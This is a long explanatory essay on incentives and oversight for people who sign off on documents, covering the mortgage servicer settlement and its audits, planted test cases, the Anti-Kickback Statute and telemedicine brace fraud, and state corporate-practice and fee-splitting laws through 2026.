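American mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and start foreclosures, faced a scandal in 2010 because their employees had signed affidavits about borrowers' debts in bulk, often without checking the records they swore they had reviewed. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed around 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one a minute. These employees were not licensed professionals, but courts relied on their signatures much as they rely on those of professionals.

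In 2012, five large mortgage servicers settled with the federal government and nearly every state. The settlement required people to review reliable evidence before signing affidavits. It also banned volume-based pay that encouraged staff or contractors to rush at the expense of care. The settlement used sampling and an independent monitor, Joseph Smith, to check compliance with these and other rules.

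Each servicer had an internal review group, separate from its mortgage operations, that tested samples of loans. Outside accounting firms working for the monitor then retested some of the same files. Smith (2016) explains in *Original Servicers' Final Compliance Update* that the groups generally chose samples large enough to estimate a 5% error rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. By the usual formulas, this takes roughly 320 files if the margin applies in one direction and 460 if it applies in both.

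A servicer failed a test if its error rate exceeded a threshold. This was 1% for wrongful foreclosure sales, 5% for the preparation of affidavits and 10% for some deadlines. The results for five servicers at a time were:

| Period tested | Failed tests |
|---|---|
| Second half of 2012 | 3 |
| January to March 2013 | 6 |
| April to June 2013 | 1 |
| Second half of 2014 | 1 |
| July to September 2015 | 0 |

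The figures up to mid-2013 come from Smith (2013), in *Oversight Update*, and the 2014 figure comes from National Mortgage Professional's *Nationwide Settlement Monitor* (2015). The group's membership changed slightly over time. The table also leaves out the first results for Green Tree, which had bought some of the loans covered by the settlement and failed eight tests when the monitor first reported on it (Smith (2014)).

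The last row covers 156 separate tests. If many of the servicers' true error rates had been close to the thresholds, a few tests would have failed by chance, so the absence of failures suggests that most rates were well within the limits. However, a servicer that prepares 100,000 affidavits could get nearly 5,000 wrong and still meet a 5% threshold.

Most failures in 2012 and 2013 concerned letters to borrowers and deadlines, but one was closer to the original scandal. In early 2013, Bank of America failed a test of whether its sworn statements to bankruptcy courts gave the correct amounts borrowers owed. Its internal group reported the failure only after the monitor's accountants asked for more information and the group repeated the test.

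### Who picks the sample

The outside retesting started from the servicers' own samples, so if a servicer had hand-picked its files, the retest could confirm every result and still give a false picture of its loans as a whole. In May 2014, an employee of Ocwen, which had taken over many of GMAC's loans, raised concerns about the independence of its internal review group. According to American Banker's *Ocwen Fails Loan Mod Compliance Test in Mortgage Settlement*, the employee alleged that Ocwen was picking its own loan files instead of drawing a statistical sample.

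Smith (2015), the monitor, decided he could not rely on some of the work of Ocwen's internal group and had an outside firm retest it. The new tests changed little. Of nine results he thought were at risk, Ocwen had wrongly reported one as a pass, on a test of whether it told borrowers about documents missing from their applications for easier loan terms (Office of Mortgage Settlement Oversight's *Ocwen Second Interim Update* (2015)). It had also reported failing a test that it had passed. Before the retesting ended, the monitor had tightened his checks on every servicer's internal group, adding interviews with employees (National Mortgage Professional's *Servier Settlement Monitor*).

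In late 2015, Ocwen still failed the timeliness test on 24.2% of its notices about insurance that a servicer buys at the borrower's expense, above the 5% threshold (Inside Mortgage Finance's *Ocwen Fails More Metrics Under Settlement* (2016)).

After a first failure, the servicer paid no fine but had to correct the cause and compensate borrowers it had materially harmed. If the problem was widespread, it had to find all such borrowers, not just those in the sample. Failing the same test again in either of the next two quarters could bring a penalty of up to $1 million, or $5 million in some cases. These are small sums for a large bank, so the cost of repairs and the publicity may have mattered more.

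The monitoring was thorough but took a lot of labor. For the first half of 2013 alone, 270 professionals spent about 97,000 hours on it, the equivalent of 47 people working for a year. It also missed some of borrowers' problems. Between April and September 2013, the monitor received 44,570 complaints that elected officials had forwarded to servicers, and he negotiated four new tests to cover common subjects such as loan changes and billing.

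The settlement probably improved how servicers handled paperwork, but the test results can't show how much. There was no comparison group, nobody had run the same tests before 2012, and servicers knew exactly what the monitor would measure. The ban on volume incentives began alongside the audits, so its separate effect is unknown. A correct affidavit also doesn't prove that the signer read the file, since better software or more careful clerks could have prevented errors before the affidavit reached her.

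### Planted test cases

An auditor who samples finished work has to wait for real errors, which may be very rare. A supervisor can instead plant a known error and see whether the reviewer catches it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by David Rahman that recommends a similar test, in which an employer secretly changes what a worker is supposed to monitor and checks whether the worker reports the change.

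Airports test baggage screeners with planted threats. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. After the screener raises the alarm or clears the bag, she learns that the item was a test and whether she caught it. Managers get a record of how often each screener catches the planted threats.

The tests also give screeners something to find, which helps because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a simplified version of baggage screening. Volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and about 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Karla Evans and colleagues found a similar pattern among radiologists in 2013. When the researchers secretly added known cancers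 to a clinic's normal breast screening, where cancer is rare, the radiologists missed about 30% of them. They missed about 12% when they read the same cases in a set where half the women had cancer.

One reason is that people stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything. Another is that they interpret doubtful evidence differently when targets are rare. Suppose a certain dark shape appears in 80% of bags with a weapon and 10% of bags without one. If half of all bags contain a weapon, a bag with that shape has an 89% chance of containing one. If only one bag in 100 does, the chance falls to about 7%. A screener who has opened dozens of such bags and found hairdryers will start to let the shape pass. This saves time and spares passengers a search, but lets more weapons through.

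Planted cases can counter both tendencies by making targets more common. If one real file in 1,000 contains a serious error and planted errors make up 2% of the queue, the reviewer meets an error about once every 48 files. Planted cases also strengthen deterrence. In the earlier example, a 5% audit needed a penalty above $30,000 because errors were rare. If one file in 100 is a planted test that a reviewer can't pass without reading, a penalty above $3,000 is enough.

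A supervisor can use planted errors to estimate how many real errors a reviewer misses. A reviewer who catches 40 of 50 planted errors has a catch rate of about 80%, with a plausible range of 67% to 89%. If she also finds eight real errors over the same period, there were probably about ten, so she missed about two. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted test cases. A planted file might have an odd reference number, arrive at a regular time or contain an error too obvious for a real draft. Colleagues can also warn each other about it. A reviewer could then catch every test while approving everything else unread. Supervisors can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real past errors and changing them often.

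Planted errors can also do harm if they leave the office. An airport machine can remove a fictional gun from the screen, but a false debt claim might reach a court, or a dangerous prescription might reach a pharmacy. The office would need a way to stop every planted file after sign-off, whether or not the reviewer caught the error. The tests also have to include the right errors. A debt-collection lawyer who is tested only on mistakes in names and addresses may become excellent at checking those and still never ask whether the client owns the debt.

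## Federal bans on paying clinicians per order

Pay rules reduce what a reviewer can gain from careless review, while audits and planted test cases make it riskier for her. The main American pay rule is a criminal law against paying for orders that Medicare or another federal health programme may cover. It applies even if the patient needed what the doctor ordered, so prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone reviewed a file carelessly.

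### Why pay per signature rewards haste

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs in which an employer can measure only some of what matters. In their theory, workers divide limited attention among the parts of a job, so better pay for one part draws attention away from the others. If a factory can count its workers' output but can't easily judge quality, paying by the piece may lead workers to make more goods of worse quality. The case for rewarding quantity weakens as quality becomes harder to measure. A fixed wage can then be the best contract even when the employer can count output accurately.

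In this theory, a fixed wage works only because people do some work without extra pay. A doctor who would open files only for extra pay would work neither quickly nor carefully on a fixed wage. Tests of the theory have had mixed results, and piece rates don't always lower the quality of work.

Still, the theory fits the review of medical orders well, because signatures are easy to count but it is very hard to see how carefully the doctor read the file. Suppose a company asks a doctor to review requests for knee braces, and a careful review takes 12 minutes while a glance takes one. The table shows what the doctor earns per hour under three contracts.

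| Contract | Careful review | A glance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 per request reviewed | $100 | $1,200 |
| $100 an hour | $100 | $100 |
| $4,000 a month for 200 requests | $100 | $1,200 |

A doctor paid by the hour gains nothing by rushing. A monthly retainer pays nothing for extra signatures, but flat pay for a fixed amount of work still rewards rushing with free time. A doctor who only glances at the 200 requests finishes in 3 hours 20 minutes instead of 40 hours and earns the same $4,000.

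A fee that depends on approval is worse. If half the requests should be refused and the company pays $20 only for signed orders, the careful doctor's earnings fall to $50 an hour, while a doctor who approves everything at a glance still makes $1,200.

An employer can create similar pressure with a quota. Suppose a clinic pays $100 an hour but dismisses anyone who signs fewer than 30 orders an hour. A careful doctor who completes five an hour would lose her job, while a doctor who just meets the quota would earn about $3.33 per signature. A company that pays a retainer can send 1,200 requests a month instead of 200 and renew the contract only if the doctor completes them all, which would take 240 hours at 12 minutes each.

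Flat pay also gives the doctor no reason to look at the file. The Gujarat experiment paid pollution auditors a flat fee but combined it with back-checks on their readings.

### What the Anti-Kickback Statute forbids

The federal Anti-Kickback Statute appears in the Social Security Administration's *Criminal Penalties for Acts Involving Federal Health Care Programs*. A prosecutor has to prove four elements.

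- **Payment.** The statute covers "any remuneration", in cash or in kind, whether someone pays it openly or secretly, directly or through others. A free holiday counts as well as a fee.
- **Intent.** The person must act "knowingly and willfully", but doesn't need to know about this statute or specifically intend to violate it.
- **A referral or order.** The payment must be in return for referring a patient or for buying, ordering, arranging or recommending something, or its aim must be to induce one of these. A doctor who signs a pre-filled form for a knee brace has ordered the brace.
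- **A federal health programme.** Medicare or another federally funded programme, such as Medicaid, must be a possible payer for the item. The statute leaves out the health insurance of the government's own civilian employees.

A company may want both a doctor's advice and her orders. The HHS Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) restated in a 2020 rule that the statute can apply if even one purpose of a payment is to induce referrals, so doing some real work for the money is not a complete defence.

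Anyone who pays or accepts a kickback can be imprisoned for up to ten years and fined up to $100,000. A claim that results from a kickback also counts as false under the False Claims Act, which the government uses to recover money.

The offence is the payment, so the government doesn't need to find a wrong decision. This makes the law less dependent than audits on errors being common enough to find. A kickback also usually leaves a trail of contracts and bank transfers. Intent is harder to prove, especially if the doctor did some work and the contract describes the fee as pay for that work.

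### Safe harbors and employees

Hospitals and clinics have to pay doctors, so the government has written "safe harbors", sets of conditions that protect a payment arrangement from liability if it meets all of them. An arrangement that fails a condition isn't automatically illegal, because a prosecutor would still have to prove the four elements.

The safe harbor for personal services covers contractors. According to Bricker's *Comparison Chart of Anti-Kickback Safe Harbors and Stark Exceptions* (2021), the parties need a signed written agreement that lasts at least a year, and the services can't exceed what the business reasonably needs. The parties must agree in advance on how pay will be calculated, and the pay must match market value. In setting it, they can't take into account the volume or value of referrals or other business between them that federal programmes may pay for.

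Until January 2021, the safe harbor required the parties to set the total pay in advance, which made it hard to use for irregular work. One commenter warned HHS OIG that requiring them to set only the method of calculating pay would let companies write contracts that looked acceptable but still rewarded referrals. The office replied that the other conditions would prevent this, and confirmed that an hourly rate or another set, verifiable formula could qualify.

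In the knee-brace example, the $100 hourly wage could qualify. A fee of $20 per signed order would not, even if the parties set it in advance, because the doctor's pay would rise with the number of orders she signs. The $4,000 retainer could qualify if it is a fair price for the work. But if the company knows that the doctor spends only three hours a month on it, the retainer might not meet the market-value condition, because more than $1,200 an hour looks like payment for something other than her time.

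The rules are looser for employees. The statute exempts "any amount paid by an employer to an employee" for work in providing covered items or services, as long as the employment is genuine. The exemption doesn't explicitly mention market value or volume. A prosecutor might argue that a bonus purely for referrals isn't pay for providing services, but an ordinary productivity bonus is much safer legally for an employee than for a contractor.

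### The Stark law and the 2018 law

Congress also restricted doctors' financial ties through the Stark law. D3Rx's *Anti-Kickback Statute Overview (42 USC 1320a-7b(b))* describes it as a strict-liability ban, so intent doesn't matter. A doctor can't refer Medicare patients for certain services, such as laboratory tests, to an organisation with which she or a close relative has a financial relationship, unless an exception applies. The exception for personal services requires, much as the safe harbor does, that pay not take into account the volume or value of referrals.

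That condition still allows productivity pay. JD Supra reports that CMS, in its 2020 revision of the rules, reaffirmed that a bonus for services the doctor personally performs doesn't break the volume-or-value test just because the hospital also bills each time. A hospital can therefore pay a surgeon per operation, even though each operation brings the hospital a fee. It can even require her to send a set percentage of her referrals to a particular provider, with exceptions for the patient's preference, the insurer's choice and her own medical judgement. But her pay can't depend on how many referrals she sends. The percentage requirement affects where her patients go but gives her no direct reason to order more.

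In 2018 Congress passed a stricter law for laboratories, addiction treatment facilities and recovery homes, which house people recovering from addiction. It applies to services covered by any "health care benefit program", according to Counsel Stack's *Illegal remunerations for referrals to recovery homes, clinical treatment facilities, and laboratories*, and that term includes private insurance. The penalty is up to ten years in prison and a $200,000 fine for each occurrence. According to the text published by FindLaw, the law exempts pay to employees and contractors only if it doesn't vary with measures such as the number of people they refer. This removes much of the freedom the Anti-Kickback Statute gives employers, but only in these three kinds of business.

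### The 2022 alert on telemedicine companies

On 20 July 2022, after dozens of investigations, the HHS inspector general warned clinicians about companies that used telemedicine to obtain their signatures (*Publication of OIG Special Fraud Alerts*, 2022). In a typical scheme, a call centre or advertisement recruits patients by offering a free or cheap item, such as a brace or a genetic test. The telemedicine company then pays a clinician to order the item, often with no patient contact beyond a phone call. In many cases the company sells the signed order to a supplier, which bills Medicare.

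The alert lists seven suspect characteristics. One is pay based on the volume of items ordered or prescribed, which the company may describe to the clinician as pay for the number of medical records reviewed. The law firm DLA Piper (2022) called this paying "on a per-click basis".

How the payment is described matters little if nearly every review ends in an order. If a doctor receives $20 for each of 100 records she reviews and signs 98 orders, the company pays $20.41 per order. If she refused 60 requests, the company would pay the same $2,000 for 40 orders, or $50 each. A company that wanted honest reviews would have a reason to keep her, but one that wanted orders would probably stop sending her records. An investigator could therefore learn a lot about a company's aims from how it treated the doctors who refused most often.

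Several of the other warning signs concern whether the clinician could have done a substantive review. She may have too little contact with the patient, or too little information, to judge whether the item is necessary. The company may offer only one product, which makes it hard for her to recommend a different treatment, and may not expect anyone to follow up. Some companies also tell clinicians which item to order. Paying these clinicians by the hour would remove one reason to rush, but it wouldn't give them the patient's real medical records or the freedom to choose something else.

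The alert didn't create a new offence. HHS OIG stressed that none of the characteristics is decisive alone and that many clinicians use telehealth properly. The alert was still listed in HHS OIG's *Special Fraud Alerts, Bulletins, and Other Guidance* in August 2026.

### Whether prosecutions have reduced improper orders

In 2018, before the first large prosecutions, about 170 Medicare providers each ordered more than $1 million worth of braces and similar equipment, and about 24 of them each ordered more than $5 million worth, according to Stephen Lee Law's analysis of billing data. They included a psychiatrist and some obstetricians, who would not normally order many knee or back braces.

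In April 2019, federal authorities charged 24 people in an investigation called Operation Brace Yourself. HHS OIG reported that the alleged fraudsters had billed Medicare over $1.7 billion and received $900 million. Clinicians working with telemedicine companies allegedly took kickbacks for prescribing braces patients didn't need. By November 2023, the investigation had led to 299 charging documents, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Remains Vulnerable to Fraud, Waste, and Abuse* (2024).

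The Justice Department announces many of its health fraud cases together in national "takedowns". In 2020 it charged more than 86 people in connection with $4.5 billion in telemedicine-linked claims, according to a release that AllOnGeorgia republished. *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 324 Defendants Charged* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Florida, reports that the 2025 takedown covered 324 defendants and more than $14.6 billion in alleged fraud of all kinds. Forty-nine of them were charged in connection with $1.17 billion in claims involving telemedicine and genetic testing, according to Alaska Native News. In 2026 the number of defendants rose to 455, according to the Justice Department's *National Health Care Fraud Enforcement Action Results in 455 Defendants Charged*.

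These totals can't show whether clinicians now sign fewer improper orders. The value of telemedicine cases was much lower in 2025 than in 2020, but the drop could reflect less fraud, fewer investigators working on it or a different way of grouping cases. A few huge cases can also dominate a total. During the 2026 takedown, for example, authorities brought back two suspects over an earlier scheme involving $10.6 billion, more than twice the value of all 2020 telemedicine cases.

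Figures for money recovered are also hard to interpret. HHS OIG expected over $5 billion in recoveries from its investigations in 2019, but that total covers far more than kickbacks, and expected recoveries are not money already collected. The Justice Department's health fraud strike forces have charged more than 6,200 people since 2007 over $45 billion billed to federal programmes and private insurers, according to NICB's *Two Sentenced to Prison for $522M Genetic Testing Fraud*. That is about $7 million billed per defendant, so the strike forces seem to concentrate on large schemes. A doctor who carelessly signs a few hundred orders for modest fees may reasonably expect to escape their attention.

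The best available evidence on ordering is a 2024 HHS OIG report on ready-made braces that need little fitting. Medicare paid nearly $1.9 billion for them from 2018 to 2020, and patients owed another $484.6 million. Some of the clinicians who ordered them had no history of treating the patient. OIG concluded that the weaknesses it found still put Medicare at risk. But the report's three-year total includes months before and after the April 2019 arrests, so it doesn't show whether improper orders fell afterward.

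Independent studies of how clinicians' orders changed after the arrests seem to be lacking. A useful study would track orders month by month, comparing clinicians who worked for telemedicine companies with similar clinicians who didn't. It would also check whether patients needed what they received, since frightened doctors might refuse to sign appropriate orders. It would need to include other products, because a company that stops selling braces can use the same call centre and doctors to sell genetic tests.

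Pay rules also leave suppliers with a motive to buy signatures. Medicare paid the same rates for some ready-made braces as for versions that needed expert fitting, although suppliers of the ready-made ones had fewer requirements to meet. An earlier audit estimated that Medicare and its patients had paid $337.5 million more for braces than private insurers and other payers would have. As long as a signature brings in a generous payment, a supplier can afford to offer the signer a lot of money for it. Lower Medicare rates would leave less money for such offers, and no one would have to prove a kickback.

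CMS has since acted on most of the report's recommendations. By October 2024 it had implemented one to identify clinicians who ordered braces for patients they weren't treating, and then decide whether to educate them or take action against them, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Remains Vulnerable to Fraud, Waste, and Abuse*. Unlike counting orders, this check can single out a doctor with 20 improper orders even if her total is ordinary.

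### Signatures that the federal rules don't cover

The Anti-Kickback Statute doesn't apply if no federal programme could pay for the item. Suppose a website sells hair-loss pills for cash and pays a doctor $20 for every prescription she signs. She has the same reason to rush as the doctor in the brace example, but the statute doesn't forbid the payment. It also doesn't cover most orders paid for by private insurance, though the 2018 law covers some of them. State law may still forbid payments that these federal laws don't.

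A company can't avoid the federal bans just by declaring that it serves no federal patients. The 2022 alert lists this claim as a warning sign when the company may in fact bill federal programmes. A clinician who sees only the files the company sends her may have no way to check.

The bans also leave a gap for employment. A clinic can pay reviewers who are genuine employees productivity bonuses that would be risky for contractors, and it can also pay them a salary and set a quota. If the reviewers are contractors paid by the hour, a quota of signed orders could help a prosecutor argue that the fee was really payment for orders. A quota of completed reviews would be harder to challenge, though it may leave just as little time for each file.

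A clinician's sign-off can be dangerous even when it doesn't order anything. In a case from the 2026 takedown, prosecutors charged the medical director of a heart-testing practice over an $89 million scheme to run unnecessary tests on student athletes. He allegedly approved abnormal results as normal, including one set in about 11 seconds, and an athlete whose enlarged heart had gone undetected later died at basketball practice, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Record-Breaking 2026 Health Care Fraud Takedown* (2026). The charges concern the whole testing scheme. But if an independent practice simply paid a doctor for each result he read, a hasty "normal" would be neither a referral nor an order, and his fee would be hard to call a kickback.

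Much human review of AI output falls into the same gap. If software drafts an order for a Medicare patient's brace and a company pays a doctor for each order she signs, the Anti-Kickback Statute can apply just as if a call centre had filled in the form. But a contractor whom a hospital pays $2 for each AI-written visit summary he approves may not be referring patients or ordering care. An insurer's doctor who earns a fee for each denial that software recommends isn't ordering care either. A lawyer who approves AI-drafted contracts at a fixed price each is outside these health care laws.

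## State fee-splitting and corporate-practice rules

The federal kickback ban does not cover most cash and privately insured care, but two older sets of state rules can apply regardless of who pays. Fee-splitting rules bar a professional from sharing fees with people who refer clients to her or manage her office. Corporate-practice rules bar unlicensed companies from owning a professional practice or directing its clinical judgement. Both are meant to prevent people who profit from volume from influencing the decisions of the professional who signs.

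### Sharing the fee

Fee-splitting became a scandal in American medicine in the early twentieth century, when surgeons secretly passed part of their fees to the family doctors who sent them patients. Modern rules can also cover companies that supply offices, staff and billing. Section 6530(19) of New York's Education Law makes it misconduct for a doctor to share fees with anyone except partners, employees and certain other professionals. It also bars a doctor from paying a landlord or management company a percentage of the doctor's income, or any other amount that depends on it.

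A percentage fee gives a management company a financial reason to want shorter visits. Suppose a practice handles 10,000 visits a year at $100 each and pays the company 20% of the $1 million. If the doctors shorten their visits and see a quarter more patients, the company earns another $50,000. With a flat fee of $200,000, it would earn nothing extra, at least until the contract came up for renewal and it could ask for $250,000.

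California is more lenient than New York. Section 650 of its Business and Professions Code bans payments for referrals, but a company may charge a practice a percentage of its revenue for other services if the amount is a fair price for them. The company then earns more when the practice's volume rises, an incentive that New York tries to remove.

Neither state's fee-splitting rule generally stops a practice from paying its own doctors per signature. If an online pharmacy pays a doctor $20 for each hair-loss prescription she signs, California could treat the money as payment for sending the pharmacy customers. If a doctor-owned practice pays her the same $20, she is earning a fee for her own professional work and no outsider shares it, though she has the same reason to hurry.

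### Who may own a practice

California has banned the corporate practice of medicine for nearly a century. The California Attorney General (2026) explained the doctrine in a brief to a state appeals court. Doctors may practise through a professional corporation, but its shareholders must be licensed. An unlicensed company breaks the ban if it controls a medical practice or merely keeps the right to do so. The ban exists partly because a doctor who answers to a company has divided loyalties, and partly because licensing depends on personal responsibility, which doesn't fit a corporation. New York also reserves the shares of doctors' professional corporations for licensed doctors.

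Florida has no general ban on the corporate practice of medicine, though it does ban fee-splitting for referrals. An investor can own a clinic and employ its doctors, but many such clinics need a state licence and a medical director, who must regularly review the clinic's bills to make sure they are lawful. Florida therefore relies on another sign-off, which a careless director could give without reading the bills.

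### How a company controls a practice it doesn't own

Where the ownership rule applies, companies usually work through a "friendly" professional corporation. A doctor owns the corporation, which provides the medical care. A management company, often called a management services organisation (MSO), supplies premises, staff and billing for a fee. The doctor signs a stock-transfer agreement that passes her shares to another doctor chosen by the management company if certain events occur.

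According to Mintz's *Continuing Activity in Application of California’s Corporate Practice of Medicine Prohibition* (2026), the usual triggers for these agreements include the owner's death, disability or loss of licence. Such triggers are useful because someone must take over the practice immediately if a sole owner dies. But many agreements also take effect if the owner sells shares without the company's approval or, in some cases, if the management contract ends.

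Suppose the company wants doctors to see 32 patients a day, but the doctor who owns the practice thinks they can properly examine at most 20. If the company can end the contract whenever it likes and give her shares to a more agreeable doctor, she will lose the practice if she objects, and the number will stay at 32. She also loses the shares if she dismisses the company. The California Attorney General argues that her ownership is then a fiction, even if the company never uses its power, because she knows that it could.

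Such an owner resembles a nominal reviewer. She has a valid licence and her name is on the documents, but she lacks the authority to reject what the company proposes.

In *State Farm v. Mallela* (2005), State Farm alleged that unlicensed people had paid doctors for the use of their names to set up medical corporations, then took the profits through inflated management fees. New York's highest court held that insurers could refuse to pay such corporations' bills under the state's no-fault car insurance. The ruling gives insurers a financial reason to find out who really runs a practice, even if no patient complains.

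A pending California case, *Art Center Holdings v. WCE CA Art*, concerns a fertility practice. Its doctors sold a 51% stake to a management company backed by private equity in 2019, according to Becker's *California attorney general defends state ban on corporate practice of medicine*. A trial court found in 2024 that the defendants had practised medicine without a licence. They had controlled the practice through an agreement that let them transfer it "from a doctor they disagreed with to a doctor of their choosing", as Ropes & Gray's *California AG Challenges the Enforceability of Succession Agreements in CPOM Models* (2026) quotes the decision.

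The appeal was still pending in July 2026. According to the law firm Benesch, no court has directly decided whether merely holding a right to replace the owner is illegal. The California Medical Association agreed with the trial court that managers had improperly controlled a clinical matter, according to the American Medical Association's *Private equity firing wrongly crossed into practicing medicine*. But the California association asked the appeals court to judge these agreements case by case instead of banning them all (Faegre Drinker's *MSO-PC Structures in the Crosshairs* (2026)).

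### The 2025 laws in Oregon and California

Oregon's corporate-practice doctrine dates from a 1947 ruling against an optical company that employed optometrists. In 2025 the state passed SB 951, which targets management companies. The amended text in the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 3410* (2025) bars them from exercising "de facto control" over a medical practice in a way that affects clinical decisions or quality of care. Having the final say over certain matters counts as control.

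California's *Senate Bill No. 351* (2025) covers medical and dental practices but restricts only private equity groups and hedge funds. The table compares which decisions the two laws forbid companies to make.

| Decision | Oregon, SB 951 | California, SB 351 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a visit | Forbidden | Not named |
| Number of patients in a period | Not named | Forbidden |
| Working hours | Forbidden (work schedules) | Forbidden |
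| Staffing | Forbidden (staffing levels, hiring and firing) | Forbidden for hiring and firing based on clinical competence |
| Clinicians' pay | Forbidden | Not named |

The first two gaps matter little, because hours and patient numbers together determine the average length of a visit. A doctor who must see 32 patients in eight hours has 15 minutes for each on average, whether the company sets the visit length or the number of patients.

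California's rules leave a larger gap on pay. An investor that can't order a doctor to see 32 patients might offer her a bonus for doing so. The older corporate-practice doctrine could still prevent this, since a state appeals court in 2023 treated setting the terms of doctors' employment as a sign of unlawful control.

Both laws let companies give advice. In California, an unlicensed company may help with hiring, billing and equipment decisions if the doctor or dentist keeps ultimate responsibility for them or approves them. A doctor or dentist who approves everything the company sends would meet this condition on paper, so a law against nominal control relies partly on approval that can itself be nominal. The allowance doesn't mention patient numbers or working hours, so an investor that sets them can't rely on it.

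Oregon also restricts stock-transfer agreements but permits them for events such as an owner's death, loss of licence or breach of the management contract. A company might therefore write a demanding contract and treat any failure as a breach, although a term that gave it forbidden control would be void. A practice or clinician that loses money through a violation can sue the management company, but an owner whom the company chose for being agreeable is unlikely to do so.

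The rules on leaving and speaking out may protect reviewers more directly, because a doctor who can resign, work nearby and explain why is harder to pressure into meeting a quota. Oregon voids many agreements that stop clinicians from working for a competitor. California bars investors' management contracts from including such clauses or clauses that prohibit comments on the quality of care.

Neither law sets a minimum visit length or a maximum caseload, so a doctor who truly owns her practice may tell her staff to spend five minutes on each patient. Both laws largely exclude hospitals. Oregon exempts telehealth companies that have no clinics in the state from its limits on owning and voting shares, but they still can't take final control of visit lengths or pay.

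### Enforcement in 2026

Oregon's main restrictions took effect in January 2026 for arrangements created after 9 June 2025, while older ones have until January 2029 to comply (McDermott Will & Schulte's *Oregon Enacts Expansive Corporate Practice of Medicine Bill* (2025)). The first big dispute began in February, when the hospital system PeaceHealth announced that ApolloMD, a Georgia company, would replace Eugene Emergency Physicians, a local group that had staffed PeaceHealth's emergency departments for 35 years.

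ApolloMD planned to operate through a new practice called Lane Emergency Physicians. According to Eugene Emergency Physicians' *Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the practice did not exist when ApolloMD won the contract, and it shared ApolloMD's Atlanta address. Its sole owner appeared to live in Illinois.

The local group sued, and federal judge Mustafa Kasubhai heard nearly 30 hours of testimony and argument. He called the arrangement a "shell game" and said he believed the owner and ApolloMD's chief executive had lied under oath (Lookout Eugene-Springfield's *PeaceHealth ER case shows that Oregon’s new medical law has teeth* (2026)). An inspector who looked only for forbidden contract terms would have found none, because ApolloMD and the practice had no written contracts with each other. Kasubhai said the lack of contracts allowed ApolloMD to conceal its control, according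 to the Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *Oregon and California put corporate medicine to the test* (2026).

Kasubhai said that the arrangement probably broke the law (Becker's, *ApolloMD, PeaceHealth 'likely in violation' of Oregon law*). PeaceHealth then returned to the local group before he ruled on the request to block the change (Michigan Public, 2026). The parties dismissed the case with prejudice on 20 May (Eugene Emergency Physicians and PeaceHealth, *Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice*, 2026).

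The lawsuit probably helped change PeaceHealth's mind, but the doctors had also refused to work for ApolloMD, and thousands of people had signed a petition. The case doesn't show whether ApolloMD's doctors would have examined patients less carefully. Doctors in the local group also alleged that a hospital executive tried to influence patient care, and the law's limits on management companies do little about such pressure.

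California's attorney general has reached two large settlements. In May 2026, Aspen Dental, which is owned by private equity firms, agreed to pay $2 million in penalties and $300,000 to patients. It had allegedly offered hygienists $50 or $100 for each sale of clear aligners. The settlement bars Aspen from offering such incentives, charging fees based on a practice's revenue, or replacing practice owners with dentists it chooses (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Announces Settlement with Aspen Dental*, 2026). It also restricts Aspen's role in scheduling patients (Ropes & Gray, *California AG Settlement with Aspen Highlights Heightened Scrutiny of CPOD Structures*, 2026).

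In June, the clinic chain Carbon Health and its co-founder agreed to pay $4.5 million. The company's contracts allegedly let it replace the doctor who owned the clinics, while the doctor could not replace the company without risking the practice (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces First-of-Its-Kind Settlement* (2026)). The penalties, about $83,000 for each of the 54 clinics Carbon Health had in California, also covered billing and advertising complaints. The required restructuring may cost more than the penalties. Both settlements still needed court approval when the state announced them, and neither company admitted liability.

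A settlement in one state doesn't necessarily change a company's conduct elsewhere. Years earlier, New York had reached its own settlement with Aspen's management company that barred the company from making patient care decisions, according to a reference in DentistryIQ's *Aspen Dental settlement raises questions about boundaries*. In September 2026, members of Congress introduced a national version of Oregon's law (OPB, *Oregon lawmakers introduce federal bill to end ‘corporate America’s chokehold’*, 2026).

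### Lawyers and auditors

Lawyers are subject to a strict version of both doctrines. Rule 5.4 of the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states follow closely, generally bars lawyers from sharing legal fees with non-lawyers. It also bars them from practising for profit in a firm that a non-lawyer partly owns or in which a non-lawyer can direct their judgement.

Rule 5.4 doesn't stop lawyers from rushing themselves or each other. Ralph Gulko approved hundreds of debt-collection suits a day at a law firm in New Jersey, which has its own version of the rule. The profits of a high-volume firm can tempt its lawyer-owners as much as they would an investor.

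Arizona abolished its version of the rule effective January 2021. It now licenses firms with non-lawyer owners and requires each firm to have a compliance lawyer. It had licensed more than 100 such firms by 2025. Utah has allowed approved firms to share fees and ownership with non-lawyers since 2020, in a supervised trial called a regulatory sandbox. David Freeman Engstrom and colleagues at Stanford studied early participants in both states for *Legal Innovation After Reform* (2022) and found little sign of serious harm to consumers. That is mildly reassuring, but clients can rarely tell how closely a lawyer read their documents, so few would complain about a nominal review.

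The SEC and the PCAOB, which regulates auditors, forbid a firm to charge an audit client a fee that depends on a particular finding or result. For example, a firm can't charge $500,000 for a clean opinion and nothing for a critical one. It can charge a fixed $500,000, but like a doctor on a monthly retainer, it then gains by finishing sooner. This ban was in force when BF Borgers copied old workpapers.

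Investors also get around accountants' ownership rules. States generally require accountants to own most of an audit firm, so investors buy the tax and consulting business, which supplies staff and services to a separate audit firm that accountants own. Grant Thornton's US business adopted this structure in 2024, when a group led by the private equity firm New Mountain Capital bought a majority of its non-audit business. The audit partners formally keep control, but as with doctors, their independence depends on whether they have the means to leave the company that supports them.

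### Whether ownership rules protect judgement

Supporters of corporate-practice rules argue that a doctor who controls her own practice can refuse a quota that an investor would impose. Patent examiners granted more applications when they had less time to review each one, which suggests that such pressure can affect decisions. The California attorney general's brief cites research in which emergency department deaths rose at hospitals that private equity had bought, and deaths were 11% higher in nursing homes that private equity owned.

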